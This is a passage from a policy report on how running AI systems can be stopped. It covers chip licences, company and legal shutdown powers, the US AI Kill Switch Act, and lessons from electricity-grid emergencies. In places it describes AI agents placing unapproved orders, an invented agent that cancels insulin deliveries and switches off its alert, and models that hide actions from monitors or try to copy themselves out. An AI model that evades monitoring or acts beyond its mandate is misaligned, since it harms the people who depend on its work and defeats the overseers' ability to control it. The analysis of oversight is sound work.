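The length of the licence determines how much time there is to fix such a fault. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and each chip requests a new one when 10 days remain. An interruption of up to 10 days at the issuer would stop no chips, but the issuer would need between 10 and 30 days to stop a dangerous system by refusing renewal. With a one-hour licence, it could stop the system within the hour, but a fault lasting an hour could stop every chip. The issuer could stagger expiry dates so that chips did not all stop together, and a second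 issuer could hold a spare key. This key would guard against accidents, but it would give thieves another target, and both issuers would have to agree to a refusal before it could take effect.

A licence also covers the chip rather than the model, and the same chip may run a dangerous agent and, a minute later, serve a hospital. An issuer that knew only which chips were in a building, not what they were running, could do little better than cut the power.

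### What companies can do today

The ways to stop a running AI system today are mostly software measures controlled by private companies, which can suspend servers, revoke credentials and close accounts. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after the Hugging Face incident and told Axios that it was aiming for fully autonomous shutdowns in severe cases. Autonomous shutdowns would remove the delay of finding someone to decide, but a false alarm could then halt a system before a human had checked it.

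Outsiders cannot easily judge how well existing measures work. Perez cites a review of thirty deployed agents, which found that most developers disclose no internal safety testing and almost nothing about how to stop their systems. Perez also had two language models each code 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases where a stop was possible but did not happen, agents and physical machines mostly lacked a technical means of stopping, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, legal authority was mostly missing. The 80% figure probably overstates the failure rate, because a system stopped before it does harm is unlikely to enter the database.

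### An agent with its model in three data centres

Suppose a developer serves a model from three data centres, each handling a third of the requests. A food wholesaler uses the model in a purchasing agent, which runs on a server at a separate hosting firm. The agent can order goods through a supplier's website and pay for them from the wholesaler's bank account. A hospital uses the same model to summarise patient records. One morning the agent starts placing and paying for orders that nobody approved.

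| Stop | What it ends | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The bank revokes the agent's key | New payments | The program, the model and new orders on credit |
| The hosting firm suspends the program | New actions by that program | The model, earlier orders, and any copy of the program on another server |
| The developer closes the wholesaler's account | The program's access to the model at all three sites | The program, which may finish steps already in its queue or call another model |
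| One data centre shuts down the model | A third of the model's capacity | The agent, once its requests go to the other two sites |
| All three data centres shut down the model | The model's service to every customer | The program, though the hospital has lost its service |
| The utility disconnects one data centre | Perhaps nothing while the generators run | The agent and the hospital's service |

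Shutting down one data centre may be the worst choice here. Each of the other two would then have to handle half of all requests instead of a third, an increase of 50%. If they lacked the spare capacity, the hospital's service would slow down or fail while the agent kept placing orders. Closing the wholesaler's account with the developer is far more precise, because it stops the agent at all three sites without affecting the hospital. The developer can do this only if someone tells it which account the agent uses.

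The hosting firm should act first if it can do so immediately, because suspending the program stops all its new actions. If the firm cannot be reached, the bank can block payments in the meantime. The wholesaler then needs to revoke the remaining credentials, or another copy of the program could use them. Shutting down the model for everyone would make sense only if these measures fail or other customers' agents start behaving the same way.

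Suspending the server is better than deleting it. A suspended machine keeps its memory, which may show what credentials the program held and which transactions it had half finished. If the hosting firm deletes the server first, the wholesaler may no longer know which accounts to close. An early power cut at the hosting firm, if it worked, could destroy the same information.

The other companies hold the rest of the evidence. The developer has the requests that reached the model and the answers it gave, while the bank and the supplier have records of what the agent paid for and ordered. Investigators can check these records against each other, which helps if the agent was able to alter the program's own log. Some companies delete logs on a schedule, so the first stop order should require all of them to preserve what they have. If money is leaving the account, the stop should not be delayed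 to copy files, but deletion can wait until they are copied. None of the forty legal and policy instruments that Perez surveyed gives a complete account of what to preserve. Without the records, nobody can say whether the fault lay in the model, the program or the wholesaler's instructions, which makes it hard to set a sensible restart condition.

### Copies, foreign compute and finished actions

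If the wholesaler had used an open-weight model, the developer would have had no account to close and no servers to shut down. Whoever hosted each copy would control the other points of interruption. A cloud operator can shut down an open-weight model on its own machines as easily as any other model. If someone runs a copy on privately owned machines, an authority has to find that person before it can intervene.

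Barnett and colleagues conclude that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very challenging once its weights are public, and they favour earlier measures. They grade limiting the release of dangerous models as technically easy, but give a "low" grade to models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a leaked copy useless elsewhere. An agent built on an open-weight model still needs accounts to act through. A bank, for example, can revoke an agent's key without knowing which model the agent uses, so connections to tools become more important when the developer has no control over the model.

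Running an AI system on servers abroad weakens some ways of stopping it more than others. If one of the developer's three data centres were in Ireland, an American utility could not disconnect it, but the developer could still shut down its own servers there remotely. An order to the developer may therefore stop more of the system than an order to the power supplier. If a foreign firm were running its own copy of the model, neither order would stop that copy, and the authority would need the cooperation of the firm or its government.

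Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. Perez notes that many deployed agents cannot roll back their actions, and calls for separate measures to contain and repair harm when a stop comes too late. With the agent suspended, the wholesaler would still have to cancel the orders, ask the bank to recall the payments and decide what to do with any lorries already on the road.

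## Who may order an AI system to stop?

Private companies control most of the ways to stop a running AI system, and few laws let anyone else decide to stop one. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, an executive order, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain binding rules on stopping, which let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require it to build in the ability to halt. The other thirty-three either don't mention stopping or mention it without legal force.

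The seven are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. Most of them provide for halting a service or a particular use. Under the California act, for example, a company that licenses out a generative AI system must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. The customer must stop using the system, which keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation.

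Perez left out laws that regulate older activities, such as driving, where companies now use AI. Some of those laws have also been used to stop AI systems, so the survey shows how little AI law deals with stopping but doesn't measure how often anyone can stop a system.

### How harmful systems have been stopped so far

Perez's incident study is a better guide to that second question. He drew on the AI Incident Database, which records near misses as well as harms, and set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. Where the models disagreed,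 he judged the case himself or applied rules he had fixed in advance, and he counted any case still undecided against his own thesis.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew their systems 76 times, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A built-in technical stop, the nearest thing to a kill switch, worked in only 32 cases. Public bodies therefore ordered about two in five of the stops, often under laws written for other purposes. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

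The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, can even order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. That remedy is too slow for an emergency, since Everalbum had ninety days to comply. The commission also relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted the models, because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy survives.

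In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it needed was missing, which Perez identifies as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. His main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any court could have stopped consulting it overnight, but the judges who heard challenges to it let its use continue, and no other body had been set up to suspend it.

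The pattern reverses for physical harm, where legal authority was the missing element in only 20% of cases, and for agentic systems, where it was missing in 14%. These systems can cause harm before any official hears of it. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. No regulator's order could have come in time. The car needed a way to detect the lorry and brake, and nobody had built one. A law that empowers officials to give orders would therefore help least with the systems that act fastest, unless it also required companies to build ways of stopping them.

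However, the agentic figure is based on 35 cases, and vehicles and robots account for 23 of the 30 in which technology was missing. Only six involved software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

The figure of 506 also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. When he reversed the 78 cases that this rule had settled after the models disagreed, the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But both models had cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases, and if all of those were counted as technical gaps, the legal share would be only about 41%. The models' answers on feasibility also matched in only 60% of incidents, compared with 80% on what had stopped the system. Perez's evidence that most of these systems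 kept running is much firmer than his evidence about why.

### Powers in the EU, Korea and Vietnam

| Provision | Who may stop the system | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person whom the deploying organisation assigns to oversee it | That person's judgement | A high-risk AI system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission's judgement | The availability of a general-purpose model on the EU market |
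| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The technology or the service |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The developer or provider, or the responsible state agency | A serious incident | The AI system |

Article 14 of the EU act, which does not apply yet, will require the provider of a high-risk system to include "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include many of those used in areas such as hiring and lending. The organisation using the system controls the button, and no public authority can press it. If a bank's staff see its credit-scoring program going wrong, they can stop it at their own bank, but other banks will go on using it. National regulators can have a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled,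 and a recall can include disabling it, but they may give the company up to 15 working days to act.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which can serve many uses and often underlies other companies' products. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop an agent that uses it elsewhere, and the article sets up no emergency procedure for reaching the cloud operators or data centres involved.

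Korea's Article 60, from 2020, comes closest to an emergency stop order. An official may act before anybody is hurt, without waiting for the company to recognise the danger. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, and a company without one might cite its absence as good cause. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. A second Korean act, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to carry out such a shutdown. It also lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

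Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. A state agency can also require a suspension "when necessary", whether or not the company has failed to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, officials may also intervene if they find that serious harm is likely. This preventive power lasts until March 2027 for most systems and until September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. After that, only the incident-based power in Article 12 remains.

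The Chinese measures mainly concern content. Providers of generative AI must stop producing and transmitting illegal material when they discover it, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Rules for human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, also require a provider to limit or stop its service when it discovers a major security threat, and to keep the records.

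### Reports without orders in the United States

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report dangerous AI incidents but give no one the power to stop the system. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Perez points out that neither law explains what the office receiving the report should do or gives it authority to interrupt the model.

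The federal position is similar. The president's executive order of June 2026 gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting one of them in charge, and it does not settle who may halt a deployed model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six AI companies signed on 29 September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for stopping a system. Because it lacked a specific power to stop a system, the Commerce Department had to use export law against Anthropic in June.

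### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

H.R. 9917, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a dedicated power over the largest developers. It covers an AI system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

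The revenue test, read literally, could exempt a new model. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Whether it would be exempt depends on whether "such technology" means the individual model or a developer's large models in general. A developer that publishes a model's weights and earns little from hosting it would also be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security could close both gaps when it revises the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

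Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release adds throttling, or slowing a system down, and Anadolu Agency adds disabling individual capabilities. The bill itself only requires the department to consider mandating these last two. The difference could matter a great deal in an emergency, because a company cannot follow an order to slow a model down if nobody has built a way to do it. The department's rules would be due three months before its voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown.

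An emergency order requires what the bill calls a covered incident, which can take any of four forms:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
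- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Events during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, or during "other structured testing" do not count.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred"; a credible risk of one is not enough. However, covered incidents are defined broadly. Only one of the four forms requires any deaths or financial damage, and an agent hiding a trivial mistake from its monitoring system would arguably qualify. Perez found only two incidents among his 1,213 in which a system resisted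 being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political theme after its operators tried to correct it.

The emergency clause requires the order to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but does not mention the harm that stopping the system might do. The duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure appears only in the clause on making rules. A Secretary could therefore satisfy the wording by matching the order to the danger, without asking which hospitals use the same model.

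A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, and must warn operators and users as soon as practicable. The department must report the incident to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

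Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency clause up to $20 million. At the higher rate, a company that earned the qualifying $500 million a year would lose all of it in 25 days. Before imposing a penalty, the department would have to give notice and hold a hearing. Violations that result from a technical defect are exempt if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The exemption is not limited to minor duties, so it could cover a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency.

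### An invented case: the cancelled insulin deliveries

Suppose a developer spent $300 million on compute for a model and earned $2 billion from it last year. A medicines wholesaler uses an agent running on the model to schedule deliveries to pharmacies, and has told it to cut transport costs. The agent begins cancelling insulin deliveries to remote towns and switches off the alert that would have notified the dispatcher. Nobody has died, and the losses are small.

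The Secretary could act that day, because the agent has hidden its actions from a monitoring mechanism and changed a safety restriction without permission. Neither trigger requires actual harm. The order would have to go to the developer, because the wholesaler does not sell access to the model and so falls outside the bill. The proportionate measure would be to suspend the wholesaler's account, which would leave the model running for everyone else. But the wholesaler's program might then call another company's model, and the Secretary could not order the wholesaler or its hosting firm to shut the program down. The developer would preserve its own records, but those on the wholesaler's server could disappear.

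If the order arrived at noon on Monday, the developer could petition until noon on Wednesday and might wait until the following Monday for an answer. The account would stay suspended throughout. The wholesaler, which would have lost its scheduling service, would have no right of petition under the bill. It would be in the same position as Legion, the software company that had to bring its own lawsuit over the June export order. If the developer ignored the order for three days, the penalty could reach $60 million. If instead its suspension tool was broken, it could escape a penalty by repairing the tool within a month. The bill does not specify when the developer could reopen the account once the wholesaler had fixed its instructions.

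Now suppose a researcher had found the problem the previous Friday, by showing in a test that any instruction to cut costs could make the agent cancel essential deliveries. The Secretary could not yet issue an order, because no covered incident would have occurred. The developer could still act on its own. Homeland Security's rules might also require the developer to have graduated measures ready for a credible risk, but the department doesn't have to include that requirement.

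This limit affects both incidents the sponsors cite as reasons for the bill. In the Anthropic case, researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has publicly identified an attack that resulted. On the public evidence, an emergency order would not have been available.

The Hugging Face case is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and even if officials won that argument, an unreleased model would still not be a commercial product.

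### Arguments over the bill

Supporters of the capability clause say it would establish a safeguard that people may wrongly assume already exists. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says in Congressman Ted Lieu's press release that no law guarantees that the leading developers can shut their systems down. Perez finds that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also contain no commitment to build the ability to stop a running model, although some promise to delay development or deployment. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to stop their agents will win customers' trust and sell into more demanding markets. If he is right, companies also have a commercial reason to build these controls without a law.

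Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, fears that the same clause would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop there when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This is a real danger if the rules reward paperwork. But a minimum can only hold back companies that would have exceeded it, and outsiders can't currently tell which companies those are because so few disclose how their systems can be stopped.

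Some supporters credit the emergency clause with broader powers than it contains. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises it for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses the words "credible risk" only in connection with the department's rules. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI wants the government to be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security, but under the bill such a threat would justify an order only if it also fit one of the four forms of covered incident. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites models that tried, in controlled testing, to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Behaviour in such tests would not justify an order under the bill.

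Thierer argues that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use the emergency clause quickly enough, and more likely to use it wrongly. With the June export order, the government decided in about a day and Anthropic complied within hours, so a quick stop was possible against a known company that controlled its model. That speed would not have helped during the four days when nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The fear of misuse has better support, since the June order was arguably a wrongful stop. But that order rested on a law with no AI-specific trigger, and the bill would at least set out triggers, a route of appeal and a report to Congress. Perez's main criticisms are that an order under the bill would have no expiry date and would not reach the cloud operators or the other companies through which an agent acts.

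Reason also warns of harm to competition, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of an American commercial drone industry. The coverage clause partly addresses this concern, because its $500 million revenue test exempts small firms. The department could lower that threshold in its annual revision, though it would have to consider the burden on small businesses. The public seems to side with the sponsors, whose press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. However, the question did not ask voters to weigh this requirement against the harm that Reason describes.

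### Earlier and rival proposals

California's legislature had passed a bill with a broader shutdown duty two years earlier. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability in certain circumstances. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would shut a model down, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The decision to shut down would have stayed with the companies. H.R. 9917 would let officials make that decision, which Perez says no earlier American proposal had done, but it does not cover computing clusters.

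A narrower California bill, the PAUSE Act, also failed to become law. If a user showed signs of crisis for a second time within 72 hours, the bill would have stopped a companion chatbot from responding until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so the company would have kept control of this decision too.

The MP Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover the machines that H.R. 9917 leaves out. It would let a minister turn off a data centre, which could work even if the developer refused to cooperate or nobody knew who the developer was. In the insulin case, a British minister could have turned off whichever data centre was running the wholesaler's program. This would have been much blunter, and might have shut down other customers' systems in the same building. Unlike H.R. 9917,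 the amendment would give operators notice where possible. The British government has not endorsed it.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious American proposal on 23 September 2026. His bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would restrict what companies may build, while H.R. 9917 concerns systems already in use. On 18 September, California's governor had taken the more cautious step of asking an expert panel to consider a kill switch, though the panel's advice would not by itself give any official the power to use one.

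In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November.

Congress also has to decide how much states may regulate AI themselves. The original version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws where they give more protection, but she had not published the text by late November. Lieu says he would reject any bill that treats federal standards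 as a maximum, and is drafting his own on testing, auditing and disclosure.

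## What do electricity grids teach about cutting off and restoring supply?

Grid operators already have an emergency power much like the one H.R. 9917 would create for AI. They can order electricity cuts to millions of people within minutes. They act when a measurement crosses a threshold they published in advance, whereas the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident under the bill.

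### From reserves to ordered blackouts

A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment because it stores very little energy. In North America, the generators spin in step so that the current alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). The generators slow down and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids (NERC), compares frequency to a patient's pulse.

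Operators first rely on reserves. A power station that can produce 500 megawatts (MW) but is running at 475 can add 25 MW within seconds. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, keeps at least 2,300 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large generating units. Up to 60% of this may come from large customers whose equipment disconnects automatically when the frequency drops to 59.7 Hz.

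When reserves run low, the grid operator declares an emergency at one of three alert levels, each permitting stricter measures than the last. In Texas in 2021, this worked as follows.

| Step | Trigger | Main measure | Time on 15 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Reserves below 2,300 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | Customers who agreed in advance to cut their use do so | 12:15 am |
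| Level 2 | Reserves below 1,750 MW, or frequency stuck below 59.91 Hz | More customers make agreed cuts | 1:07 am |
| Level 3 | Reserves below 1,430 MW | The operator orders load shedding | 1:20 am |
| Automatic relays | Frequency of 59.3 Hz | Switches disconnect a first block of about 5% of demand without waiting for an order | About 1:54 am, for a small part of the block |

Operators may also ask the public to save electricity before ordering any cuts. Ordered load shedding is supposed to rotate, so that one neighbourhood gets its power back when another loses it. The automatic relays are for cases where the frequency falls faster than people can react.

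### Who may give the orders

Each region of the North American grid has a reliability coordinator, which monitors it and has the highest authority over its real-time operation. Under NERC's mandatory standards, power companies must follow the coordinator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal, and transmission operators run the high-voltage lines.

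ERCOT, the reliability coordinator and balancing authority for its grid, is an example of the coordinator model of centralisation. During the 2021 emergency it told transmission operators how many megawatts to shed, and they and the local utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. ERCOT had warned the state's utility commission the previous morning that it might have to declare an emergency, but its own control room gave the orders to cut supply.

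Coordinators also have to deal with one another. On the morning of 16 February, MISO, which runs a grid stretching from the Canadian border to Louisiana, cut the power flowing through its grid to SPP, the neighbouring operator to the west, to protect its own lines. As a result, SPP had to shed as much as 2,718 MW of demand. Later that day, MISO was short of power in the south. It asked its neighbours to let it send 3,700 MW there, above the usual limit of 3,000 MW, because some of this power would flow over their lines. They studied the request and refused within 20 minutes because the extra power would have overloaded their equipment. MISO then shed 700 MW of its own customers' demand. An AI authority in one country could similarly protect its own users at the expense of another country's.

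### How close Texas came to a total blackout

Extreme cold pushed demand on the ERCOT grid to a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. From about 10 pm, power stations with a combined output of roughly 6,000 MW failed or reduced output within three hours. ERCOT first ordered a cut of 1,000 MW in demand at 1:20 am, and the frequency was back at 60 Hz six minutes later. But power stations kept failing, and a second order for 1,000 MW at 1:45 was too small.

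At 1:51 am the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on relays that protect generators from running too slowly. If the timer had run out, the relays would have disconnected generators producing about 17,000 MW, and the whole ERCOT grid might have gone dark. ERCOT ordered much larger cuts, and the frequency rose above the limit after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. By 2 am ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW of load shedding in total.

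The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. FERC and NERC conclude that the grid operators were still right to order the cuts. They mainly blame power stations that weren't ready for the cold and a gas supply that failed in the same weather.

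Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures that the generating units should have withstood, according to their owners' specifications. Regulators had recommended better winter protection after a similar event in 2011. An authority could be misled in the same way if it relied on AI companies' own descriptions of their shutdown tools or fallbacks, and would do better to test them.

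### The power cuts that worsened the shortage

Many of the wells and processing plants that supply gas-fired power stations need electricity themselves. Utilities in Texas had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations, that they were not supposed to disconnect. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on those lists. When utilities shed load, they therefore cut off some of the facilities that supplied fuel to the power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse.

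The ordered power cuts worsened a shortage that had other causes, but nobody knows by how much. Storm damage was cutting off gas facilities at the same time, and FERC and NERC describe the extent of the outages due to load shedding as "unknown". Across the wider region, problems with gas supply caused 27.3% of power-station outages and reductions, and the ordered cuts explain only part of that figure. Freezing equipment caused 44.2%.

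ERCOT did not expect its orders to affect the gas supply, partly because it did not choose the circuits. The utilities could see the circuits but may not have known which power stations depended on the customers on them. Some operators in SPP's region handled this better by telephoning gas companies during the emergency and either leaving them connected or checking that they had their own generators.

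An AI authority could create a similar loop during a shortage of compute. Suppose it cut off, as a low priority, a small scheduling firm whose software sends out the engineers who repair data-centre cooling systems. A cooling breakdown would then last longer and further reduce the supply of compute. A list of important customers would not prevent this, because the firm matters only through how others use its service. The authority would have to trace dependencies beyond the first link, which the private contracts described earlier make difficult.

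Texas responded with Senate Bill 3, which requires officials to map the electricity supply chain every year and identify the facilities that need priority. A gas facility can qualify as critical only if it has prepared to operate in a weather emergency. This matters because keeping the power on at a gas plant does little good if its pipes freeze.

Adding customers to the protected list also leaves fewer to share the cuts. Texas had to keep at least 25% of demand available for the automatic relays, and its ordered cuts reached about 28%. If hospitals and other protected customers had accounted for another 20% (an invented figure), the cuts would have fallen on the remaining 55%. Each of those customers would have been without power about half the time if the cuts had rotated evenly. In practice, utilities could not rotate the cuts properly, and they disconnected some of the circuits meant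 for the relays, so those circuits could not have helped if the frequency had plunged again.

### Restarting after a total blackout

If the Texas grid had collapsed, ERCOT would have needed a black start, which means restarting a grid without outside power. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric, can start on their own. Operators use these to energise a line and start a larger station, adding customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced. This creates a small working grid, called an island. Operators match the frequencies of separate islands before joining them.

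Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on 28 April 2025, after a blackout at 12:33 pm. The official factual report, quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years. By 3:30 pm Spain had eight electrical islands running, and its grid had partly reconnected to the rest of Europe, according to Power Peak Digest. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission system at 12:22 am the next day and Spain's at 4 am, almost 15 and a half hours after the blackout. Some early attempts failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, credits hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco. Those links therefore made the restart less dependent on power stations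 that could start without power from the grid.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final findings of a 49-member expert panel on the blackout, led by specialists from two unaffected operators. The panel found that a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators reducing output or disconnecting caused the voltage to rise rapidly, which made more generators disconnect.

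Voltage varies from place to place, so one measurement could not have revealed the whole problem. Many small solar installations disconnected because of high local voltage, even when transmission-line voltage was within limits (World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*). Digital Substation, a trade site, adds that there were too few measuring devices to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the collapse. It also describes a requirement to test black-start equipment every three years, or after significant changes to certain control systems.

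An AI service might need a black-start plan of its own. For example, if a cloud operator's engineers log in through a system that runs on the same cloud, a complete outage could lock them out of the machines they have to restart. They would need a separate way to log in that they had already tested. They might also have to reconnect customers in groups, since a backlog of requests could overload the service as soon as it returned.

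### When data centres leave the grid together

A sudden loss of demand can also endanger a grid, because generators then produce more power than customers are using. In July 2024, 60 to 70 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, quickly reduced generation to match. According to the press report that MishTalk quotes, the loss was not large enough to create a crisis.

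How fast the frequency initially changes after such a loss depends on the grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines:

initial frequency change per second = (lost load × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × machine rating)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated output from their stored energy alone. The machine rating is their combined capacity, which engineers give in gigavolt-amperes (GVA). For an invented grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a rating of 90 GVA, the loss of 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of demand at 60 Hz gives

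(1.5 × 60) / (2 × 4 × 90) = 90 / 720 = 0.125 Hz per second.

The frequency rises because the grid has lost demand. If nothing responded, it would climb by half a hertz in four seconds. But generators begin reducing their output within seconds, so the formula describes only the first moments.

The invented grid stores 360 GW-seconds of energy (4 × 90), slightly more than the 254 to 349 that ERCOT recorded during the 2021 emergency. At ERCOT's lowest value, the same loss of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.18 Hz per second. PJM is connected to the much larger grid that covers eastern North America, so the real 2024 event would have had a much smaller effect on frequency.

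A bigger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, when a high-voltage line in northern Virginia failed and data centres again switched to backup power. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the lost demand at 3.8 GW, though other accounts put it at just over 3 GW. PJM called it the largest such event in its history. Electricity flickered for about ten minutes as far away as Chicago, Boston and Miami, but there was no widespread blackout. Dominion Energy, the local utility, said it had not disconnected anyone and that the data centres' own control systems had made the switch (The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*).

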